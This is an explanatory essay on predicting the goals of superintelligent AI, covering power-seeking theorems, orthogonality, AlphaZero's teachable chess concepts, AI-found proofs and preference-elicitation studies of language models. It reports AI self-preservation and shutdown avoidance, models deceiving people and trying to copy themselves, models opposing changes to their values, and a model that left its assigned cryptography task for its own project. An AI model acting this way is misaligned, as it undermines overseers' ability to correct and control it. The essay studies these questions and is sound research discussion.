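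The towers in the desert don't support any such conclusion, because few goals would lead a machine to build them. The pipes and cables would be fairly likely under many hypotheses about what the machine wanted, and much less likely if geology were the only cause.

Yudkowsky warns that we can't predict that an agent will use a strategy just because it's better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. To predict that a machine will gather resources, we have to believe that no better plan works without them, and the machine may know of plans that we don't.

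### A fork in the road

A small model shows how to predict an agent's choice without knowing its goal. The agent comes to a fork. The left path leads only to outcome A. The right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose outcome B, C or D. Since we don't know what the agent wants, we give each outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1.

The agent should go left only if A has the highest value of the four outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so the right path is best with probability 3/4. If the right path kept *n* outcomes open instead of three, it would be best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent for 99 outcomes.

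If A is shutdown, three quarters of these random agents would avoid it, even though we never assumed that any of them valued survival.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves much more general results of this kind. It defines an agent's power in a given position as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average across a range of goals. In our model, an agent that can only reach A gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose the best of B, C and D gets 3/4, so the right-hand path gives the agent more power.

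Their results don't require an assumption about how probable each goal is. Suppose the four values are 10, 7, 5 and 0. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, six give A the 10, and the other 18 favour going right. The split is the same for any four different values, and this is what "most" means in the claim that most goals favour keeping options open.

The general theorem guarantees a weaker result than three to one. It applies when one choice offers options that match all of those offered by another, and perhaps some more. The first choice is then best under at least as many assignments as the second. If an assignment makes the left path best, swapping the values of A and B makes the right path best. Each assignment that favours the left is therefore paired with a different one that favours the right, so at least as many assignments favour the right as the left.

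Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning values to these situations therefore favour escaping the ghosts, even though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring system.

More options are not always better, however. Suppose one road leads to three towns, and another leads more directly to two of the same towns. The first road gives a traveller more power, but it is the better choice only if the traveller values the third town most. If travellers value the towns at random, that is true of one in three. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same probabilities to show that power-seeking isn't best simply by definition.

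An agent that cares only about its next step also has no reason to keep later options open. The theorems don't cover agents that make mistakes or can't see their whole situation, as every real agent does. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to such agents, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Most possible goals and the goals people build

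Philosophers have mostly accepted the mathematics but questioned what it implies about real machines. Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. He very much wants his monthly pay, but that is far from wanting control over humanity. Similarly, an argument that AI will want some power doesn't show that it will want enough to take everyone else's.

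Bostrom could reply that if we count everything Thorstad cares about, robbing a bank wouldn't serve his goals. That seems right, but it weakens the prediction. An agent that cares about many things has many reasons not to take power, and we can't tell how strong those reasons are without knowing what it cares about.

Thorstad also questions how the theorems count options. Shutdown could be replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. It might count sheep in each one. If the fork's left path led to 100 such states rather than to A alone, random values would favour the left path with probability 100/103, or about 97 per cent. Either agents would behave like this, in which case people could make them safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would notice that all the states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy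 with the second answer, but if it is right, the number of states on each side of a fork is a weak guide to which side an agent will choose.

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can imagine swapping the values he gives these two outcomes, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out the other way. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone who treasures an oak tree won't cut it down for wood, however many other possible people would.

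Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap, since designers usually try to give a system good goals. Suppose designers succeed 90 per cent of the time in making an agent that prefers shutdown, outcome A, to everything else, and that the agent's values are random the other 10 per cent of the time. The agent will then avoid shutdown in three quarters of the failures, or 7.5 per cent of all cases. This is much less than the original 75 per cent, but 75 out of a thousand such agents would still avoid shutdown.

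How worrying this is depends on whether failed attempts produce random values. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which would be a failure but not a dangerous one. Other near misses have larger effects. In one experiment he describes, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests when there were plenty of keys around. Thorstad thinks this is less likely with systems that have learned from a large part of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would act.

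In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence. He calls a goal random if no outcome is more likely than another to have a high value and we can't rule out any pattern of values in advance. He uses these assumptions to describe our ignorance, not how engineers build AI. He also assumes that the agent always chooses whatever gives it the best result on average, which he admits is a substantial assumption.

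Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often won't help us predict what an agent will do. A ship gives its owner more power than a mine for some purposes and less for others, so we can't say which an agent would choose until we know something about its goals. The idea is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be at least as well placed as it could be in any other position, whatever it wanted.

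Other philosophers are more sceptical. Tarsney cites Nathaniel Sharadin, who criticises such arguments in general, and J. Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. That could give an AI a reason to keep people around, though perhaps not in charge.

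### Whether intelligence brings shared values

We could predict much more if intelligence itself led minds towards the same final goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning that AI could kill everyone, believed something like this in 1998. In the discussion of Vinge's essay, he argued that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is ultimately good, and more likely to act on it. He noted that this assumes moral questions have true answers, and that if they don't, he could be "suicidally wrong".

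Bostrom disagreed in the same discussion, saying it was a mistake to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier goal. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine.

Yudkowsky's early argument depends on *moral realism*, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. It also requires that intelligent minds discover the moral facts and that the discovery change what they want. Bostrom allows that moral facts might motivate anyone who fully understood them, but says that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever is needed for that understanding. A good confidence trickster, for example, may know exactly how much his victims will suffer and use that knowledge to choose them.

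Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals, but a machine that outdid people at everything would have general intelligence, so it could presumably consider whether its goals were worth having. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the risk argument still holds after a careful analysis of the concept. One difficulty for the objection is that a machine needs some standard for judging its goals. A paperclip maximiser that judges by its existing goal will conclude that it should keep that goal, because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

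In *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods* (May 2026), Zsolt Tanko argued for shared values without relying on moral realism. He was responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he took to say that the goals of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be completely unintelligible to people. He thinks any superintelligence would have to value the true, the beautiful and the good. It would value truth because it couldn't act effectively on a false picture of the world, and beauty because elegant theories tend to be simple and to apply widely. It would value the good because it would have to keep itself going, so some things would be good or bad for it, and this concern would come to shape everything it thought about.

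The book compares predicting such a mind to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which we can do without following each molecule. Tanko borrows the comparison to say that we can also predict a superintelligence's values without predicting its actions.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept much of this. A paperclip maximiser would want accurate maps and would probably like an elegant theorem, because both would help it make paperclips. One commenter asked how Tanko's values differed from convergent instrumental goals. Tanko agreed that he could put his argument in those terms, but denied that the good would be only instrumental. His argument for that denial is the weakest part of his case, since a tapeworm can also do well or badly, and what is good for it isn't good for its host. The commenter also worried that a superintelligence might find more beauty in spirals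 than in human beings.

Tanko doesn't claim that a superintelligence would treat people well. Golem XIV would fit his prediction, because it cared about truth and had no interest in what its builders wanted. If he is wrong and machines wouldn't share our values, we might still understand theirs, as we do the paperclip maximiser's.

### Goals that nobody can state

The 3/4 probability of going right at the fork doesn't depend on why the agent values one outcome more than another. It might prefer C because of some property that no human could ever grasp. This answers part of Sober's objection that a hypothesis about unknown purposes gives no probability to anything we observe. If nearly all goals would lead a mind to protect its power supply, we can expect it to do so without knowing what it wants.

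However, we had to decide what counted as an outcome. We counted shutdown as a single outcome, but a mind with a goal beyond our concepts might see important differences between events that look identical to us. If it distinguished a hundred kinds of shutdown, the numbers would be the same as for Dreamland, and it would probably go left. People who can't state its goal can't easily check whether they have counted outcomes the way it would.

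Claims that "most" goals favour something are also based on goals we can describe. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent strategy as one that contains the best plans for most "compactly describable goals". Its examples are making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed, and filling the galaxy with happy beings, all of which are easy to describe in English. A goal that we can't express might be just as short in some other mind's vocabulary, but we have no examples to test, so we don't know whether the same strategies would serve it.

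Bostrom's arguments also assume that an agent's goal extends into the future, which gives it a reason to survive, and that resources and technology help it achieve that goal because, in his words, they "facilitate physical construction projects". A mind that cared only about whether it had acted in a certain way in the past, or that wanted the world to go on without its interference, might have no use for more matter and energy. The ocean in *Solaris* would be such a mind if the newspapers in the novel were right that it was a cosmic yogi, and Banks's AIs that immediately leave the material universe might be too.

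Matter and energy can be useful even for a goal that doesn't involve building anything, because every mind we know of runs on something physical. A machine that wanted only to contemplate some truth beyond human concepts would still need electricity, and with more of it could contemplate for longer. If its goal took time to achieve, we could reasonably expect it to resist anyone who tried to cut off the supply. We could predict much less confidently how many power stations it would want, because that depends on whether any amount of contemplation would satisfy it.

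## Machines that already outdo people at games and mathematics

Predictions about what almost any superintelligence would do are hard to test, because nobody has one to observe. But machines already outdo every human in a few narrow fields, and experts have studied how these machines behave. For each case we can ask whether observers knew the machine's goal, whether experts could have foreseen its actions, and whether they could understand them afterwards. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal but couldn't foresee its moves. Later machines are a better test, because they learned much of their skill without human teachers and so had more room to become strange.

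### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. According to Google DeepMind, which made it, AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, one to select moves and one to predict the winner. It learned first from thousands of games between experts and then by playing against versions of itself.

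On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players learn not to do this so early, because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. A professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that no experienced human would have played it. After the match, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, in a statement that History of Information reprints.

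About 325 points were empty at the time, so someone who knew nothing about Go would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of guessing the move at random. The estimate based on how people play was about thirty times smaller, so knowing a lot about Go made the move harder to foresee.

But the same statement gives the same estimate, 1 in 10,000, for a move Lee played in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost. People also play moves that almost no one else would, so the rarity of move 37 is very weak evidence that AlphaGo thinks in a way people can't follow.

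Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of moves like move 37 while playing against itself. Because training involves a good deal of chance, a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have tried such moves, and so never have learned that they were good. If that is right, move 37 was a chance discovery that another player, human or machine, could have made or missed.

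Nobody watching doubted that AlphaGo was trying to win. Lee said he had thought of it as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until he saw this move and decided that "AlphaGo is creative". People don't usually call a move creative unless they see some merit in it, so his remark suggests that he at least partly understood it. This is weak evidence, because it is easy to admire a move once the player who made it has won. Stronger evidence would be people learning an idea from a machine and then using it in positions they had never seen.

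### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games or being rewarded for playing like a person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could still detect many human chess concepts in its network's activity. This supports Minsky's view that different minds will arrive at similar ideas, at least when they face the same problem under the same rules.

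AlphaZero plays better than any human, though, so it may also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for them. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many ways in which the game might continue. They took the continuation it preferred and compared it with others that it rated lower. At each step, the network's state is a long list of numbers, which they called *z*⁺ for the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ for a worse one. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

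*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A concept, on this definition, is something that AlphaZero's preferred plan consistently has more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the sign.) Many lists of weights may pass, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The concepts they found were therefore likely to be ones that AlphaZero had learned late.

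Most of these concepts were no use for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

- A concept had to be teachable to another machine. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- A concept had to be new. They kept it only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

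Between 1.7% and 1.8% of the concepts passed both filters. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four grandmasters who then tried to learn some of them: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles tested the same concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

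| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop further forward, to a square where a black pawn could advance and threaten it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour looks like a waste of time, but it draws the pawn forward and leaves a weakness in front of Black's king that later lets White give up the queen and come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would be lost. After reading AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the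 move "clever" and correctly explained what it achieved. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

Another grandmaster did less well with a concept about gaining space while a pawn behind. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before any teaching, then rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards. Each stage had only four puzzles per concept, so it is hard to tell whether the concept or chance caused a failure like this.

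Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They also suggest that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves. A comparison group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games could have settled this, but the researchers ran that comparison only with a machine pupil, which improved much less on the random positions.

Still, this is about the closest anyone has come to the test we imagined for the ocean, in which people study under a Saturnian interpreter and practise sorting instruments. The researchers try to describe the concepts in words but warn that their descriptions may miss a good deal and that a truly new concept may need a new term. The grandmasters seem to have picked up some of these concepts anyway, from examples alone. If so, people can learn those concepts even though human chess lacked them.

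The study can't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that people can't learn. The researchers discarded nearly all the concepts they found and kept only those that another machine could learn quickly. Most of the rejected concepts may have been familiar ideas, or tricks that worked in a single position. But the researchers would also have rejected any concept that nobody could teach.

### Proofs that nobody expected

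Chess and Go allow few legal moves each turn, so a spectator could have pointed to even the most surprising one. Mathematics gives a machine much more freedom. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems. Vitalik's *What AI math is like* (2026) mentions faster ways of multiplying whole numbers and matrices, the refutation of a central hypothesis about how hard certain puzzles are, and a quantum attack on a type of cryptography.

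One of the year's results comes with an unusually full account of what the machine did and what people did. It concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps. A related problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places, takes about *n*³. Experts thought nobody could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier, in which one of the blog's writers called both conjectures "widely believed" but admitted that this was mainly because many people had tried and failed to find faster methods.

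Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a method that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*). Claude also wrote out the main results for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Theorists care that the exponents fell at all, although the new 3SUM exponent would save only about 1 per cent of the steps for a list of a million numbers, even before counting any extra overheads.

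Both problems come down to multiplying two tables of numbers when we want only some of the entries in the answer. Each entry is a sum of products, such as 2×4 + 3×5 = 23, which takes two multiplications. The new method can replace those two with seven. In a simplified version by Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, we could get the same 23 from

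3×5 + (−1)×1 + 4×6 + (−2)×1 + 1×(−8) + 1×1 − 2×3.

Without an explanation, this would probably look like a mistake. Five of the numbers behind these products can take any value. They are all 1 here, but other values would also give 23. With the right choices, the first six products also appear in the calculations of other entries, so we compute them only once. If each of them is used in *k* entries, and every entry also needs one product of its own, each entry takes an average of 1 + 6/*k* multiplications. When *k* is 81, that is about 1.07 instead of 2, not counting the extra additions.

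But when *k* is 81, the rule applies to tables with about 10²⁶ rows, far more than any computer could store. Vitalik calls most of the recent AI algorithms "galactic", meaning they are faster in principle but not at any size anyone would use.

Experts came close to foreseeing the method. The trick with seven products comes from a paper that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and Don Coppersmith used it a year later to build a way of multiplying tables. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried approaches like Claude's with other formulas, without success. They knew the goal and had roughly the right plan, but they didn't foresee that the formula from Schönhage's paper, in print for more than forty years, would work where the others had failed.

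Once they saw the proof, they understood it well enough to improve it. They simplified the algorithm, extended it to a harder version in which the questions arrive one at a time, and replaced one of Claude's steps with already published results. Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett posted their simpler proof, with weaker exponents. In Arbital's terms, Claude's strategy was uncontainable only in the weak sense, because people hadn't thought of it but could see why it worked.

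AI helped with these explanations too. Karingula and Lovett used a "large research swarm of AI agents" to look for simplifications, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to check details and help with the writing. This gives some reason to hope that people can come to understand opaque means in general, since the machines that produce baffling results may also get better at explaining them. But we can't judge from the speed of these explanations how well people would have managed alone.

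### Solving faster than understanding

A result that has had less attention came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about puzzles with *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. It held that, in the worst case, the work needed to find out whether all the conditions can be met grows by at least some fixed factor with every extra choice. Claude found a method whose work grows more slowly. Lean has checked the proof, but the page that hosts the paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

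Mathematicians are then in the strange position of knowing that the result is true but only partly why, like Edward's child with the chess program.

Many mathematicians dislike this. Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies are harming the subject by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI settled one of the biggest open problems in the field.

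The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the insight mathematicians really want. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of insight, because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies now often rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to write them up properly or isolate what is new. The medallists fear that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless people are willing to do this work.

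The mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took people decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and that this need not be a defect.

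The two sides disagree about what mathematics is for, but neither claims that the new proofs are beyond human understanding. The medallists complain about speed and neglect. Nguyen's example is a proof too long for one person to hold in mind, so the obstacle is limited time or memory rather than a concept humans can't grasp. The labels and complaints are only months old, and mathematicians have often needed years to understand important proofs by other people.

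It would be more worrying if specialists studied one proof for a decade, with all the help they wanted, and still couldn't explain why it worked. A proof that Lean accepts starts from definitions people can read and follows rules people chose, so even then a patient person could check any single line, though the whole might make no sense to anyone.

However, this reassurance comes partly from how people judge machines' results. They accept a result when it passes a test they can apply, such as winning a game or getting a proof through the proof checker Lean. If a machine had an insight that it couldn't turn into a proof in a human formal language, nobody would count the insight among the successes of 2026.

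### Goals that people supplied

In all these cases, people had chosen the goal in advance and could state it in a sentence, such as surrounding more territory, checkmating the king or finding a faster algorithm. The machines could therefore surprise people only by how they pursued it. Even if experts fully understood AlphaGo's moves or Claude's proofs, they wouldn't learn from them whether people could understand the goals a machine formed for itself.

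Even a goal that people give a machine can differ slightly from the one they have in mind, and this may partly explain AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues point out that human players get tired. When they are ahead, they tend to simplify the position and win quickly, and when a game is heading for a draw, they may complicate it in the hope that the opponent will blunder. AlphaZero's training didn't reward quick wins, and its opponent was always as strong as it was. It sometimes wins slowly, in a way that a grandmaster would find peculiar. Its goal is to win, without the human preference for winning quickly, but a spectator who assumed that it had the same goal as people might suspect some deep and foreign purpose.

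The 3SUM result is a more interesting exception because nobody had asked for it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that an Anthropic employee was using an internal model to investigate open problems in cryptography, and asked it to verify and improve some constructions whose security depends on a certain problem being hard. The model "instead developed this algorithm", which solves that problem faster than researchers had thought possible. It produced 16 million tokens, or fragments of text, in that session without human input.

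This is the closest of these examples to a machine choosing its own project. One session is limited evidence, but the choice is fairly easy to understand. The constructions relied on typical cases of the problem being hard, so testing them meant trying to solve such cases, and the model dealt with those first. It then went on to the hardest cases, which the test didn't require, though a human researcher who had got that far would very likely have done the same.

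## Experiments on what language models want

Language models are a better test than AlphaZero of what a machine would want on its own, because developers can't directly write a goal into them. Developers adjust a network until it behaves as they like, and hope they would also like whatever drives produce that behaviour. People who have thought hard about this disagree about how strange those drives are likely to be.

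### A tangle of strange drives

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises their argument in a reply, training rewards an AI for certain behaviour, and the AI ends up with a complicated mixture of inhuman drives that happen to produce that behaviour. On this account, the same drives lead the AI to do something catastrophic when it becomes more powerful or meets situations unlike those it trained on.

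Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people ended up wanting sugar and sex, and now they make sweeteners and contraceptives. An AI's drives might similarly differ from what its training rewarded.

They also argue that a large mixture of drives would probably include at least one that is impossible to satisfy fully. The AI could then always do slightly better by using more matter and energy, whatever its other drives were.

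The popular image of this view is a 2022 cartoon of a language model as a shoggoth, one of the shapeless servants in Lovecraft's story, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for what pretraining produces, and the mask for the polite manner that later training adds.

The cartoon doesn't show which kind of strangeness to expect. A tangle of ten thousand drives might involve no closed concepts and still take too long for anyone to describe, like the distances between grains of sand. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require an inexpressible goal, since an alien one would be dangerous enough.

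### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith isn't convinced that the drives will be so strange. Pretraining uses mostly human writing, so a model has to learn very early what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness". Natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors a drive to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. AI developers don't face that obstacle. Carlsmith accepts that a model can know what honesty is without caring about it, but he thinks a concept that a model already has is more likely to shape its motives.

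He also looks at how models have misbehaved so far, such as by deceiving people, trying to copy themselves elsewhere and resisting being switched off. He thinks that in most of these cases the model was pursuing a recognisable goal, such as finishing its task or preventing harm, or had slipped into a recognisable character. A few cases may show a drive for power or survival for its own sake, which is also easy to understand. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue to pursue a really strange goal.

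This record is some evidence against the pessimists, but it may make their case look weaker than it is. Investigators report deception or self-preservation when a model's behavior fits those descriptions, but if a model did harm for a reason nobody could state, they might well call it a malfunction.

Carlsmith complains about selection in the other direction. He says people worried about AI treat each bizarre incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easy.

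The rest of Carlsmith's reply would matter even if the drives were strange. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, and people still find them reliable enough to use. An AI might similarly refuse to do dangerous things for reasons quite unlike ours. Carlsmith wants AIs to judge an action by what kind of action it is, like a person who won't tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later. An AI that checked whether an action followed its instructions, and stopped if it didn't, wouldn't need to share our hopes for the distant future. Even an AI with one insatiable drive might not try to take over, if it was averse enough to the steps involved or expected to fail.

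However, he finds it quite plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be very strange if we really understood how they make decisions, and some of their reasoning traces give him a creepy impression of an alien mind. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. An AI that pursues a long-term goal may find a harmful way to achieve it that its scruples don't rule out. He thinks that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous", though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

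If he is right about refusals, people might be able to live alongside an AI with a goal that can't be put into words, at least for a while. But they could trust its refusals only in situations fairly similar to those they had tested.

### Asking models to choose

One way to find out what a model wants is to offer it choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B.

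A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often it chose each one. They then tried to summarise all its answers by giving every outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. In their version, an outcome's utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for wavering. The model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

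Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its middle. If a parrot has an average utility of 1, a toaster has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

If a model preferred a parrot to a toaster, a toaster to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot, its preferences would form a circle, and no set of numerical utilities would predict its answers well. Tossing a coin for each of those three choices would produce a circle one time in four. The largest models produced circles less than 1 per cent of the time. The utilities also predicted the answers of more capable models better than those of weaker ones.

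Consistent answers don't prove that a model wants anything, since a good opinion poll might be just as consistent. So Mazeika and colleagues looked for other signs that the utilities were meaningful.

- They offered gambles. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- They described situations that made a good result more or less likely. The larger models valued these situations roughly in line with where they would lead. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, this pattern disappeared.
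- They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.
- They looked inside the networks and found that a simple formula could estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, with better accuracy in larger models.

Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the utilities describe more than how the models answer quiz questions. The 60 per cent figure also means that many choices didn't match the utilities' predictions.

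### What the models seemed to value

More capable models had more similar preferences, even when different companies made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. This similarity is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if each training run produced its own arbitrary drives, though the models could all share the same strange ones.

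Many of the preferences were fairly human. Given a choice between $1,000 now and more money later, GPT-4o discounted the future much as people do. The models' political preferences clustered on the left. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which fits instrumental convergence.

Other results were uglier. To compare how much a model valued different groups, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

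*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

These exchange rates are the least trustworthy part of the study. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of (difference in *b*)/*a*. With a difference of 2.3 and an *a* of 1, the rate is about 10 to 1. If *a* is 0.5, so that the model's choices depend half as much on the number of lives, the same difference gives about 100 to 1. A shocking exchange rate may therefore mean that the model is insensitive to numbers, as people often are, and has only a slight preference between the countries.

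The questions also required an answer of A or B, so a model that thought all lives were equally valuable could not say so. Swapping the order of the options cancels out a habit of choosing the first one, but not a faint association with the name of a country. The study relies mainly on what models said they preferred, and a model might act differently if it had real lives to save.

Carlsmith notes that an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences at each moment and still not pursue one fixed goal over time, which limits what we can infer from the consistency. For example, a person can refuse to lie today and again tomorrow without trying to minimise the total number of lies.

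This method might detect an inexpressible goal, but only indirectly. People wrote all 500 outcomes in English, so if a model cared about a difference that no human concept captures, none of the outcomes would describe it. Some outcomes would still serve the goal better than others, so the model might rank them consistently in a way nobody could explain. As in the last test for the desert towers, people could then make accurate predictions without being able to explain them in words.

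Mazeika and colleagues had most of what they needed for such a test, because they had the utilities and access to some of the networks' internal activity. But they looked for values they could name, such as money, power and nationality, and didn't try to measure how much of the ranking remained unexplained after accounting for everything they could describe. Even a large unexplained part could have come from something mundane, such as the wording of the options.

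### Errors that point in no direction

A model with a fixed goal of its own should go wrong in a fairly consistent way. Hägele and colleagues built their study of the "hot mess" around this idea. Their split of errors into bias and variance follows a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

A kitchen scale that should read 1 kilogram might average 1.3 over many weighings, so its bias is 0.3 and its squared bias is 0.09. If the variance of its readings is 0.03, the total error is 0.09 + 0.03, or 0.12. *Incoherence*, in this sense, is the share of the total error due to variance, which here is 0.03/0.12, or 25 per cent. It would be zero if the scale always read 1.3, and 100 per cent if the readings varied but averaged 1 kilogram.

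They applied this to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and a questionnaire about AI safety, using models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The link between longer reasoning and scattered errors held in every setting. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

Hägele and colleagues' firmest result comes from comparing repeated attempts at the same question, which they did because harder questions might both lengthen reasoning and make errors less consistent. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were considerably less consistent. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the inconsistency, since a model may also reason for longer when it has already gone wrong.

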